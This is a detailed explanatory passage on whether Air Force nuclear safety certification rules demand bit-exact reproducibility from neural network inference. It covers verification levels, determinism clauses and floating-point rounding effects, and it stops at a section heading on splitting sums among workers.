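# Bit-exact reproducibility of neural network inference and nuclear safety certification

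## Nuclear surety certification and how a neural network runs

Bit-exact reproducibility means that a computation gives output identical in every bit each time it processes the same input. Neural networks, the trained programs behind most current artificial intelligence, often lack this property even when their files have not changed. This matters for nuclear safety certification because a military authority examines one exact set of software, data and settings (the certified configuration) and then relies on the system in the field to behave as the examined one did.

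In the United States, this certification is part of a wider programme of nuclear surety. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines surety as the safety, security and control measures that guard against nuclear weapon incidents, unauthorized detonation and loss of weapon effectiveness. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) adds accidents and hazardous exposure to radioactive material. The 2024 instruction defines certification as a military department's determination that procedures, personnel, equipment, software, facilities and organizations can safely perform their assigned nuclear functions.

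### The four surety standards

Everything rests on four standards. Each calls for "positive measures", meaning design features, procedures and safeguards, and in plain words the measures must prevent:

1. a nuclear explosion from a weapon that has been in an accident or incident, or that a crew has jettisoned;
2. deliberate prearming, arming, launch or release of a weapon, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
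3. inadvertent prearming, arming, launch or release, both in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones such as a fire;
4. unauthorized access or unauthorized actions, physical or digital, that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized prearming, arming, launch or release.

(Prearming sets the system up so that arming, launch or release will start the sequence towards detonation. Arming readies the weapon itself, so that a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system.)

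The word "digital" is new to the fourth standard, which used to require only adequate security, as in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996). According to the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the set of standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The new wording does not bind the services immediately, because the 2024 instruction delays any change to the standards until the services have revised their own rules.

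The instruction defines "prevent" more weakly than ordinary speech does, as minimizing the possibility of an undesired event, and expressly disclaims absolute assurance. The four standards contain no numbers, and the Department of Defense's *The DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Elements* (1996) calls them qualitative. Warhead hardware does have numerical limits. Under the 1996 criteria, the chance that malfunctioning components set off a warhead before launch, in normal storage and operation, must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime. But this limit assumes that the warhead receives no input signals except specified ones, such as monitoring signals. A mistaken arming command from a computer is not one of the specified signals, so the limit does not give software a permitted error rate.

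### Who develops, who verifies, who certifies

The Department of the Air Force's manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended August 2022) contains its rules for weapon software. The manual's definition of software includes configuration files, external parameters and data files as well as code. Under that wording, the file that holds a network's trained numbers would count as software, although it contains no instructions.

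A program manager appointed by the Air Force's acquisition chief is ultimately responsible for meeting the manual's requirements. The manager names a Development Organization to write the software and, when the Air Force Safety Center requires it, an independent Verification Organization to examine it. The verifier must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. The two may not belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, their chains of management may not meet below the head of a major command or the director of an agency. Someone who leaves the verifying team may not join the developers for three years or one software release cycle, whichever is longer. The verifiers may not tell the developers how they test, which prevents the developers from writing software to fit the tests.

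The Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch decides which requirements apply, approves the choice of verifier and reviews the results. The Center then grants nuclear safety design certification and announces it in a letter. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A* describes the letter as notice that all design certification actions are complete.

The software needs more than that letter before it can enter service. The Department of the Air Force's instruction *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, amended March 2026) makes safety design one of four components of design certification. The others are compatibility between the weapon and whatever carries it, approved safety rules for operating the system, and approved technical orders (the military's binding manuals). A unit must then qualify its people and pass an inspection. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center runs this larger process,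 signs the summary at the end, and keeps the Master Nuclear Certification List, the official register of certified items.

Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, reports that more than 80 specialists met for three days to rewrite the software manual. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* dates the meeting to June 2025 and says the new edition was expected that year. Anyone relying on a particular paragraph of the 2022 text should first check whether a newer edition has replaced it.

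### Critical signals and the two kinds of independent verification

The Department of the Air Force's software manual sorts the software on a nuclear bomber by its relation to critical signals, and some categories get more scrutiny than others. A critical signal is an action or message that deliberately helps activate a critical function (one that readies a nuclear weapon for use), or that disables such a function to make the weapon safe. The manual lists seven types: authorize, prearm, launch, release, arm, navigation validation (confirming the target's location before the fuze becomes active, and protecting the targeting data) and the safing command, which puts the weapon into a state where it cannot detonate.

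Each signal runs along a path from human intent, the act of an authorized person, to the function itself. Many components on the path matter little to safety. For example, a converter has no safety impact if it passes along an encrypted prearm message that it cannot read or meaningfully alter. A component has a safety impact if its design lets it interpret the signal. It also has one if it could alter the signal so as to activate a function wrongly or stop the system from returning to a safe state, unless the receiver can check the signal's integrity and source. Software is nuclear critical if it has such an impact or could block a safing command.

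If a launch command fails to get through, the manual generally treats the failure as a reliability problem, whereas losing a command to stand down is a safety problem. An erratic component that only withholds permission therefore has very different safety implications from one that might grant it or lose a safing command.

Independent verification has two levels. In the less strict, the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), a team examines requirements, design and code to establish that the software does what the nuclear safety requirements demand. The team may reuse the developer's test procedures. The stricter Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) includes everything in an NSATE and must also establish that the software performs its authorized functions when authorized "and nothing else". An NSCCA team assumes that a flaw may be deliberate. It writes its own procedures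 to look for sabotage and unintended actions, and it protects its tools and records against tampering. Both analyses end with a bit-for-bit comparison between the software the developer delivered and the software the team verified.

As a guideline, NSCCA applies to any component that initiates, affects or validates a critical signal, and to anything that shares unpartitioned memory with such a component. NSATE covers software less directly connected to critical signals, including navigation, the handling of targeting data and much test equipment. For updates that don't change the nuclear code, the developer often needs only regression testing, which repeats selected earlier tests.

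### How a neural network computes

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. A small image classifier may have thousands of weights, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions.

The input reaches the network as a list of numbers: pixel brightnesses, radar returns, codes for words. A layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. For one output *z* of a simple layer with *n* inputs,

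*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

where the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are weights and *b* is one more trained constant. The layer usually then applies a fixed function to *z*, such as replacing a negative value with zero. It repeats this with a different set of weights for every output, and the resulting list becomes the input of the next layer. Multiplications and sums make up nearly all of the work. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications and about as many additions.

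The last layer produces logits, one raw score for each possible answer. A classifier's possible answers are labels, and the program reports the one with the highest logit. A language model's are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next, so a single different choice can change everything that follows. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. The alternative is to draw a token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits.

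During training, a program shows the network many examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the network only computes. Training again from the start normally produces different weights, and so a different network, even if the purpose is the same. A fielded weapon system would run inference, and nothing in the formula above is random. With exact arithmetic, the same weights and input would give the same logits on any machine. But real processors round after nearly every step, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions.

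### Three meanings of identical behaviour

Someone who claims the fielded network is "the same" as the certified one may mean any of three things. File identity means that the program and weights match, bit for bit, those the authority approved. Run-to-run determinism means that the same input gives the same output bits every time on a fixed hardware and software configuration. Cross-platform reproducibility means that the same input gives the same output bits on different processors, with different math libraries, or with the work split among a different number of processors.

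A toy network shows how the order of addition can change a network's output. Suppose it has two labels, "launch" and "glare", and runs on a processor that keeps only four significant digits after each addition. (Real processors keep more and work in binary, and the numbers here are chosen to exaggerate the effect.) For one image, the launch logit is the sum of three products, 1000, 0.04 and −1000, and the glare logit is 0.02. Adding from left to right, 1000 + 0.04 gives 1000.04, which rounds to 1000, and subtracting 1000 leaves a launch logit of 0, so the network outputs "glare". If the processor adds 1000 and −1000 first, it gets 0, and adding 0.04 makes the launch logit 0.04, so the network outputs "launch".

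If processor A splits the sum among several workers and adds the products in whatever order they arrive, it has file identity without run-to-run determinism. A checksum would confirm that the files have not changed, but the same image may be classified as glare on one run and as a launch on the next.

An engineer fixes this by forcing processor A to add from left to right, so every run on A now outputs "glare". Processor B also adds in a fixed order, but its library starts with the two large numbers, so every run on B outputs "launch". Both processors are deterministic, but they always disagree on this input. The engineer could not discover this by repeating the test on A, even a million times.

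Two machines can report the same label without computing the same bits. If the glare logit in the example had been 0.5, both machines would have reported glare even though their launch logits differed. Matching labels and matching bits don't imply file identity either, because a program compiled for processor B is generally a different file from the one compiled for A, even if the weights are the same and every output agrees. Moving to new hardware therefore breaks file identity for the program almost by definition, and the useful question is whether the outputs stayed the same.

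### Where a network might sit

Sensor classification is an obvious candidate for a neural network. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information. A decision-support system would do more, such as summarize reports or compare options for a commander.

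These uses may fall outside the Department of the Air Force's software manual. Critical signals begin with human intent, and a warning classifier runs before anyone has formed that intent. The manual exempts aircraft mission planning software on similar grounds, because the operator establishes intent by entering the targeting data. The same reasoning would seem to cover a network that only informs a person, though the Safety Center makes the final decision on what the manual covers. Such an exemption would be a safety concern, because a false report of a launch could shape the intent itself. Nuclear command and control has a separate directive on safety, security and control, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot tell what it requires of software.

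Closer to the weapon, the manual's guidelines bite. A network that located a missile by matching camera images to a map would provide navigation information, which normally calls for an NSATE. The requirement can lapse if the weapon system combines at least two independent navigation sources that work on different physical principles, but the software that combines them would then most likely need an NSCCA. For a network that watched the fence of a weapon storage site, the answer depends on the guard. If a person takes part in the protection, the guideline is NSATE; if the software is solely responsible, it is NSCCA. (Security systems that the National Security Agency or another accepted body has certified are exempt from both.)

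Test equipment may be the most plausible place for a neural network. The manual allows general-purpose computers there but bars them from components that impact critical signals. However, a network used to evaluate test readings could pass a broken part. The manual calls for an NSATE when software checks a critical component before installation, and when a false pass could hide damage to the parts that make the weapon safe.

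Outsiders can't easily judge how much of this is under way. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, included AI integration when he described current modernization work. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that AI in nuclear operations is for now "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although progress continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

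The Air Force may have already certified a learned component for a nuclear critical function, although this section names no example. The place to check is the Master Nuclear Certification List, for which the software manual refers readers to the Nuclear Weapons Center's certification office. The list might not settle the question, because the Department of the Air Force's certification instruction calls for program managers to provide enough information to identify each item positively, and a name and version number could do that without revealing that the item contains a neural network. Remarks about priorities, like those of Correll or of Scharre and Depp, don't establish what has been certified.

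## What the Air Force rules require to be identical

About a dozen paragraphs in the Air Force's software manual call for something to stay the same, whether the files, the way the program executes, or the hardware and tools around it. None mentions neural networks or states outright that the same input must give the same output bits. The manual mixes requirements with guidance, often within a single paragraph, so how tightly these paragraphs bind a network depends on their wording.

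### "Shall" and "should"

The Department of the Air Force uses "shall" for binding requirements and "should" for guidance. A tier number after nearly every requirement shows who may waive it. A typical paragraph opens with a "shall" sentence and continues with a "should" sentence, often more specific, about the evidence that verifiers need. Under paragraph 8.3.3, for example, the program office *shall* field only certified configurations. Verification *should* prove that the certified configuration and the one to be fielded are identical, and it *may* do so with a bit-for-bit comparison.

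Clauses worded with "should" are guidance, but a developer who ignores one has to convince the Safety Center in some other way that the program complies. Still, some of the clauses that look most damaging to neural networks are only guidance, or apply to only a small part of the software.

The main clauses are below. Unless the last column narrows it, a clause covers any software that goes through an NSATE or an NSCCA.

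| Paragraph | Wording | What it calls for | Narrower scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5.1, 4.6.2 | should | Independent rebuild and bit-for-bit comparison | |
| 8.3.3 | shall | Only certified configurations in the field | |
| 8.2.1.4 | shall | Coding standards that mandate deterministic execution | |
| 9.2 | should | Software reproducible in compilation and execution | Programs that run on processors |
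| 9.2.5 | shall | The same static memory map on every run | Programs that run on processors |
| 8.15.5 | shall | No memory allocation after start-up | |
| 8.16.2 | shall | No non-deterministic execution sequences | Software that cancels critical signals or issues safing commands |
| 8.8.2 | shall | No wear-levelling, unless tests cover every case | Stored data that can directly affect software with an effect on critical signals |
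| 5.1.1.6, 5.1.2.5 | should | New verification after a change of processor or tool chain | |
| 5.1.3.2 | should | Evidence that rebuilt software is identical | Nuclear critical software |
| 5.3.1 | shall | Final verification on production-equivalent hardware or a demonstrably equivalent emulation | |

### The same files

The bit-for-bit comparison at the end of an NSATE or NSCCA should start with a rebuild, in which the verifiers compile the developer's source code with their own copy of the tool chain (the compiler and the other programs that turn source code into machine code). The developer should supply only the tools and data the verifiers need to duplicate its setup, and the verifiers should get everything else from the original suppliers. They then compare their build with the file the developer delivered, and where necessary they disassemble that file (translate its machine code back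 into readable instructions).

A match shows that the delivered file was built from the source code the team examined, with nothing added. But two builds of the same source code are sure to match only if compilation is reproducible. Some compilers write the date or a folder name into the file, so the builds can differ in a few bytes that never execute. This is presumably why the guidance mentions disassembly.

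The comparison can't catch a corrupt compiler, because both sides use the same one and would get the same corrupt output. The manual requires developers to acquire compilers in ways that keep malicious code out, such as blind buys, in which the seller doesn't know that the customer builds nuclear weapon software. It doesn't require the compilers to be certified.

For a neural network, the rebuild covers the program that runs it, including the math library. Developers may use commercial or open-source software only if its source code is available and they have fully reviewed it (real-time operating systems have their own rules). This would rule out a math library that its vendor ships only in compiled form. The weights come from training rather than a compiler. Whether they count as source or as build output becomes important once someone retrains the network.

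Other binding rules protect the certified files during transfer to the weapon and once they are inside it. A developer who stores critical software on write-once discs must compare the copy with the original, using software other than the program that wrote the disc. The weapon system must use secure boot or a similar method so that it runs only trusted applications, and it must finish loading and verifying its files before it executes them. If the software detects an unauthorized change to its executable code while running, it must stop all critical signals and go to a safe state. A neural network poses no special difficulty for these rules, because a checksum works as well on a file of weights as on a file of code.

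A network that kept learning in service would break these rules, though. The manual bans software that modifies its own instructions. Even if weights are data rather than instructions, the manual counts data files that affect a weapon's operation as software, so the first update would leave the weapon with an uncertified configuration. The required memory protection would also interfere with learning, because it makes constants read-only.

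When a developer turns a design in a hardware description language into a custom chip, the finished chip has no program file to compare, so the verifiers must instead show that the production chip is "logically equivalent" to the source code. (For reprogrammable logic devices, they must show that the programming file matches the source.) Two circuits are logically equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. Logical equivalence is the closest the manual comes to requiring identical output bits, and it would apply to a network built directly into silicon, but the test only compares a chip with its own design, not with another processor.

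### The same execution

Under paragraph 9.2, developers should make software reproducible "during compilation and during execution". The main target is just-in-time compilation, in which a program generates some of its machine code while it runs, often to suit the processor or the size of the data. Verifiers could examine the delivered file and never see the instructions that execute in the field. The paragraph describes the technique as unacceptable and recommends only Ada, C and C++ for new software. JAX and PyTorch, two popular neural network toolkits, can both compile just in time, and engineers normally use both from Python. A developer would have to translate the finished network into one of the recommended languages and compile it in advance. This is extra work, but a fixed network doesn't need to generate code as it runs.

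The binding version is paragraph 9.2.5. Software must use the same static memory map on every run and after every reset, so that each piece of code and data always sits at the same address. The evidence should also show that the program has no "run-time dependent configurations". That phrase would seem to catch a math library that times several kernels at start-up and keeps the fastest, since the winner could differ from one start to the next. (A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication.)

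Paragraph 8.15.5 forbids the program from allocating memory after startup. A program that requests memory while running may get a different address each time, depending on what it did before, and may eventually get none. Image classifiers can comply easily because engineers know the size of every layer in advance and can reserve the space at startup. A language model needs more memory as its text grows, so its developers would have to set a maximum length and reserve enough memory for it.

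Related rules keep old data in memory from affecting the software. The software may not contain uninitialized variables, which hold whatever value was already in memory, and it must fill volatile memory with zeros or a known pattern before the main application runs. An uninitialized variable could easily affect a network, because if the variable that accumulates a layer's sum doesn't start at zero, the sum includes a stray number that changes from run to run.

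A program could satisfy all of these rules and still lack run-to-run determinism. Suppose four workers each compute part of a sum, and the program adds the parts in the order the workers finish. Even if the executable is the certified one, every number is at its assigned address, and the program allocates no memory, the order of the additions still depends on timing, which the rules so far don't fix.

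Two other clauses do cover timing. Paragraph 8.2.1.4 requires developers to enforce written coding standards that mandate deterministic execution. This requirement applies to everything that goes through an NSATE or NSCCA, but it regulates the code only indirectly, through the developer's standards, and it doesn't define "deterministic". A developer could write a standard that fixed the order of tasks and the maximum length of every loop without mentioning sums. A careful verifier would probably still object to the four workers, and the text would support that objection but not settle it.

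Paragraph 8.16.2 is far more explicit. It bars any technique that contributes to "non-deterministic execution sequences", including distributed resource scheduling, dynamic memory allocation, assigning work to processors or cores at run time, and any algorithm that uses random execution. (Whether drawing tokens with a recorded random seed counts as random execution is a harder question that belongs under sampling.) On a plain reading, the paragraph rules out the four workers. It also rules out a graphics processor that assigns parts of a calculation to whichever core is free, even if the result never changes, because the ban applies to the execution sequence, not the output.

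But paragraph 8.16.2 applies only to software that cancels a critical signal after the operator withdraws permission, or that issues a safing command. It is one of a group of rules on real-time processing, whose stated purpose is to keep software from locking up or shutting down unexpectedly. The concern is that a command to stand down could arrive late or never. Under the same group of rules, the speed of other critical signals is not a safety concern.

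So the ban would apply in full to a network that monitored a weapon for faults and decided when to send the safing command. It wouldn't apply to a network that matched camera images to a map for navigation, or to software that initiates a launch signal but leaves cancellation to another component. That launch software still needs an NSCCA, the strictest verification there is. It seems to be exempt from the ban because other rules guard against a false launch. The software must receive two distinct human affirmations before it issues the final irreversible signal, and it must check all preconditions before it issues any critical signal.

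Designers can also move the safing duty to a small device, described in the manual, that sits between the main processor and the critical function. The device monitors for a regular "keep alive" message and deactivates every critical function if the messages stop for too long. The developer then has less to prove about the reliability of the real-time software on the main processor. If the design also rules out a failed cancellation or a failed safing command, the real-time rules no longer apply. A network on the main processor might then be exempt from paragraph 8.16.2, but the monitoring requirements and the coding standards on deterministic execution would still apply.

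The manual applies the word "deterministic" to the content of data only in a few passages about error correction. Software may try to repair a damaged authorization code, or the unique signal that prearms a weapon, only through "mathematically deterministic" error correction such as a Reed-Solomon code, which adds redundant data so that a receiver can calculate the original. A network trained to clean up noisy messages would presumably fail this test even if it gave the same answer every time, because it would be guessing the code from learned patterns rather than calculating it.

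### When variation is acceptable

The rule on wear-levelling is the only place where the manual allows a mechanism that behaves differently over time and states what a developer must do to use it.

Flash memory wears out after many erasures. To spread the wear, a controller keeps moving the data, so the address the program uses (the virtual address) points to different physical locations over time. If everything works, the program still reads the same values. The manual nevertheless treats this movement as a problem that "degrades confidence in the verification activities," because the verifiers tested one arrangement of the data and the weapon will use others.

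The rule therefore bans wear-levelling on memory that keeps data between runs, if the data can directly affect software that can affect critical signals. A developer can still use wear-levelling there by testing every possible combination of virtual and physical address, and may run these tests in simulation. The manual recommends putting the address-translation software in its own component. Memory that the system reads only during start-up, before it can affect any critical signal, is exempt.

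Exhaustive testing is realistic for flash memory. A device with 4,096 virtual and 4,096 physical blocks has about 17 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. Sums are much harder to test exhaustively. Twenty products can be added in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which would take a computer 77 years to try at a billion orders per second. Real hardware allows far fewer orders. With the four workers, the partial sums can arrive in only 24. But testing those 24 orders covers only one input, and rounding differs from one input to the next. Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 brightness levels, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values, which is too many to test. A developer who wanted to follow this precedent would therefore need either a mathematical proof that covers all inputs or a fixed order of addition.

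### The same machine and tools

When a program office moves a component to a different processor (re-hosting) or rebuilds it with a changed tool chain, the component should go through the same level of verification it would normally need, even if the source code is unchanged. A component that needed an NSCCA the first time needs another, although the team should focus on the effects of the change. For a neural network, those effects would include any difference in rounding or in the order of additions. The guidelines contain no threshold below which a numerical difference stops mattering.

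The guidelines are less strict for a rebuild with the same tools. For example, if an update to a bomber's display software also recompiles the nuclear critical software, the developer should run regression tests and provide evidence that the nuclear critical part is identical to what the Safety Center certified, "possibly by comparing intermediate build steps". The finished file can't match the old one because it also contains the new display code, but the developer can compile each part separately and compare only the nuclear critical one.

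The developer must do the final verification with the production software on hardware equivalent to the production system, or on an emulation or simulation that is demonstrably equivalent. For a conventional program that works mostly with whole numbers and logical conditions, a good emulator gives exactly the same results as the real chip. An emulator for a neural network would also have to reproduce the chip's rounding and the order in which it adds numbers. A team that tested a network on data-centre processors and fielded it on a small embedded chip would have to show that the two are equivalent to meet the requirement. The final regression test must run on production-equivalent hardware, with no option to use emulation.

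The manual describes what counts as the same environment most fully in its rules on software from other agencies. The Air Force accepts software that the National Security Agency has certified, or that the Department of Energy has qualified, without certifying it again, but only if the operating and development environments are identical to the original ones. The development environment includes the processor architecture, clock rate, operating system and compiler. The list is strict enough to include clock rate, which affects timing but normally doesn't change the result of a calculation. It omits several things that can change a network's output: the math library version, the number of cores sharing the work, and the number of inputs processed together. The word "include" suggests that the list isn't meant to be complete, so a verifier could add them.

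The Department of the Air Force's companion manual on weapon system design treats hardware similarly. It counts some items as already certified only while they stay in their "original, unmodified condition". Modifications to non-specialized equipment need the Safety Center's approval if they could affect the software.

These rules make frequent retraining impractical. Many software companies release updates as soon as automated tests pass, a practice called continuous delivery. An attachment to the software manual bars this practice for nuclear critical software and for anything else that needs an NSATE or NSCCA. The attachment also calls for nuclear critical software to receive no data or command messages from software under continuous delivery, and for status information to flow only outwards. This would prevent a program office from keeping a frequently retrained network outside the nuclear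 critical software and sending its results in as data. A network updated every week could still read the weapon's status, but it would have to stay fixed between certifications if it sent data to the nuclear critical software.

### What the text leaves unsaid

The Air Force has a detailed safety framework for weapon software that would apply to a learned component as to any other, though its drafters evidently had conventional programs in mind. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that safety frameworks for AI in nuclear systems are not yet in place, which is partly right for this software.

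The Air Force rules contain no general requirement for bit-identical output, although much of the process depends on something like it. If a verification team runs 10,000 tests and every one passes, the team has learned how its own copy behaved in those tests. To conclude anything about the weapon in the field, it has to assume that the same inputs would produce the same results there. That assumption is justified for a conventional deterministic program because the fielded file is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one and the hardware is equivalent, so the rules don't need to require matching output separately. Regression testing rests on the same assumption, since it makes sense to repeat only selected tests if untouched code still does what it did before.

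File identity checks are meant to show that software will behave the same way. If the order of addition in a neural network varies, the network can pass every check and still produce different outputs from the same input.

The rules could be read more loosely. The verifiers test against nuclear safety requirements, which are functional goals, and a program might meet all of them even if the last few bits of its results vary. For example, a classifier might give the same label whether a logit is 7.3120 on one run or 7.3121 on the next. The text doesn't clearly exclude such a program, except where paragraph 8.16.2 applies or the developer's own coding standards forbid it. But someone would still have to show that the label never changes, for every input the system might meet and every order in which it might add numbers. The wear-levelling rule, which is the nearest precedent, requires every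 case to be covered.

### Deviations

A program office that can't meet a requirement, or isn't sure that it can, should obtain a deviation, which is formal approval not to comply. Although this provision says only "should", a separate binding rule allows the office to submit its final software for certification only if the software meets every nuclear surety requirement for which the office has no approved deviation.

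Under the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the parent instruction of the software manual, a system that meets all the safety design criteria needs no further risk management. If a system fails a criterion and its designers reduce the risk in some other way, they must carry out a probabilistic risk assessment. The assessment combines the chance of an adverse nuclear event over the system's lifetime, on a scale from one in ten to one in a trillion, with its severity, on a scale from damage to a weapon up to a full nuclear detonation. The resulting risk is rated low, medium, serious, high, very high, extreme or existential, and must be no worse than "high". The major command that runs the system handles acceptance of risks up to that level, and anything above it goes through the Nuclear Weapons System Surety Group to the Office of the Secretary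 of Defense.

For a network without run-to-run determinism, this means estimating a rate that is hard to measure. In an invented example, a system classifies one image per second for 20 years, and rounding differences change the label on one image in a million. The system would process about 630 million images, and about 630 of them would get a label that depends on timing. The analysts would then have to estimate how many of those changes could reach a critical signal and what would happen next. The rate would also depend on which images the system receives in service, since only those with a very small margin are at risk.

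A developer who makes the network deterministic may be able to claim compliance with the execution clauses and skip this part of the assessment. This is a strong practical reason to prefer bit-exact inference, even if the numerical differences are almost always harmless.

### The 2025 rewrite, and other rulebooks

These rules come from a text that the Air Force intends to replace. Segura describes the aims of the 2025 drafting session as stronger safety criteria, more flexibility for the programs that develop weapons, and rules that keep up with emerging technology and cyber requirements. For a neural network, these aims could conflict. More flexibility might allow programs to demonstrate equivalence instead of identity in more cases, while new cyber requirements might tighten the rules on file integrity.

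The new edition is overdue. The Air Force's publications site still carried the 2022 text in July 2026, and there has been no public sign of a replacement since. The 2022 text is out of date in at least one place, where it quotes the fourth surety standard as it read before the Department of Defense revised it in 2024.

A photograph from the session, *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write* (Catanach, 2025), shows Loren Teigland, a software surety engineer at the Safety Center, taking questions from the participants. Another of Catanach's photographs shows Teigland presenting proposed changes to "Section 4.3.1.2", a paragraph number that doesn't exist in the current manual. The current paragraph 4.3 is a single block of text about nuclear safety requirements, so the drafters were apparently reorganizing the chapter on verification. Paragraph numbers will probably change even where the rules don't. The 2022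 amendment had already simplified the wear-levelling rule and revised the testing requirements for re-hosted software, but it added nothing about learned components.

Other public rulebooks contain little that is comparable to the Air Force rules. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) covers the department that designs and builds the warheads. Its objectives are broad, such as preventing accidents and unauthorized use, and giving two agencies a say in the surety of each weapon. They are about as general as the four surety standards, and far more general than rules on compilers and memory maps.

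NPFC's *Nuclear Weapons Systems, Safety, Design, and Evaluation Criteria for* (1993) is a 98-page handbook of design criteria for the weapon systems of the Naval Air Systems Command. It is now listed as inactive. The Army gave up its own nuclear weapons in the early 1990s and has no obvious counterpart. The Navy must have software rules for its submarine-launched missiles, but no public document seems to set them out in comparable detail.

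## Rounding and the order of additions

A network's logits can change with the order of the additions because processors round intermediate results. The size of the change depends largely on how many bits the processor keeps for each number. Whether the change alters the network's answer depends on the margin between the two highest logits.

### Number formats

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. It has a sign, a fixed number of significant bits, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Neural networks mostly use three formats, whose precision Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, give as 24, 11 and 8 bits:

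| Format | Total bits | Bits of precision | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest relative rounding error, *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 24 | 0.00000012 | 0.00000006 |
| FP16 | 16 | 11 | 0.00098 | 0.00049 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |

(Some papers list 23, 10 and 7 bits instead. The first significant bit is normally 1, so the formats don't store it.)

BF16 has only about three decimal digits of precision and contains about 65,000 numbers in total, according to *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (Higham, 2020). The gaps widen as the numbers grow, so 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 are consecutive BF16 numbers. Google proposed the format because its experiments suggested that training suffers more from a narrow exponent range than from low precision. BF16 therefore keeps the exponent range of FP32 and gives up precision to fit into 16 bits.

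### How large the error can be

If fl(*a* + *b*) is the result the processor returns for *a* + *b*, the standard model of rounding is

fl(*a* + *b*) = (*a* + *b*)(1 + *e*), with |*e*| ≤ *u*

where *u* is the value in the last column of the table. The model assumes that the processor rounds to the nearest available number and that the result isn't too large or too small for the format.

IEEE 754, the main standard for floating-point arithmetic, requires the processor to return the exact result of an addition, correctly rounded. Every compliant processor therefore returns the same bits for the same two numbers, format and rounding mode, and swapping the two numbers doesn't change the result. Copies of a network can differ when they group additions of three or more numbers differently. Floating-point addition is non-associative, because (*a* + *b*) + *c* and *a* + (*b* + *c*) round different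 intermediate results.

For a sum of *n* terms, added one after another, the first-order error bound is

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (*n* − 1) *u* (|*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + … + |*x*ₙ|)

"First-order" means that the formula ignores products of rounding errors, which are negligible when *n* times *u* is far below 1. *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation* (Hallman and Ipsen, 2022) gives a more general version that replaces *n* − 1 with the height of the addition tree, which is the largest number of additions that any one term passes through. Adding the terms in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, reduces the height to about log₂ *n*.

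For 1,024 products in FP32, the rounding error bound is about 0.00006 times the sum of their magnitudes when the processor adds them one by one, and about 0.0000006 times that sum when it adds them in pairs. In BF16, adding them one by one gives a factor of about 4, so the error could exceed the sum itself, though the first-order formula is no longer valid at that size.

The bound depends on the magnitudes of the terms, not on their total. If large positive and negative products nearly cancel, a small total can have a large relative error, as in the earlier toy network with products of 1000 and −1000.

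Real errors are usually much smaller than the bound because some results are rounded up and others down, so the errors partly cancel. Hallman and Ipsen also prove a bound that grows only with the square root of the height, but it assumes that rounding errors are random and average zero, and it holds only with a chosen probability. A verifier who has to cover every case can't rely on it, because in ordinary arithmetic the numbers being added determine each rounding error.

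### An example by hand

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show the effect in BF16 with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The next BF16 number above 1.0 is 1.0078125, so a sum between the two rounds up only if it is above the halfway point, 1.00390625, and rounds down to 1.0 if it is below.

Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. (BF16 can't store 0.0016 or 0.0027 exactly, but the errors are too small to affect the result.) Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078125 than to 1.0, so it rounds up to 1.0078125.

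If 0.0016 and 1.0 are added first, the exact sum, 1.0016, is less than halfway to the next representable number and rounds to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.0. Each small number is too small to change the result on its own, although their sum is large enough to do so. Neither order gives the true sum of 1.0043, and the two results differ by one in the last bit.

In FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers. But in another example from Yuan and colleagues, with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last bit of the result in both formats.

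Real hardware often keeps intermediate sums in a more precise format than BF16. For example, under Intel's specification for BF16 hardware, as Higham describes it, the hardware multiplies two BF16 numbers and adds the product to a running total in FP32. If the program then stores the finished total in BF16 for the next layer, the final rounding removes most of the differences caused by the order of additions but greatly enlarges a few. Suppose two orders give FP32 totals of 1.0039061 and 1.0039064. These lie on either side of the halfway point between two adjacent BF16 numbers, so one rounds to 1.0 and the other to 1.0078125, which turns a difference in the seventh decimal place into one in the third.

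### Splitting a sum among workers

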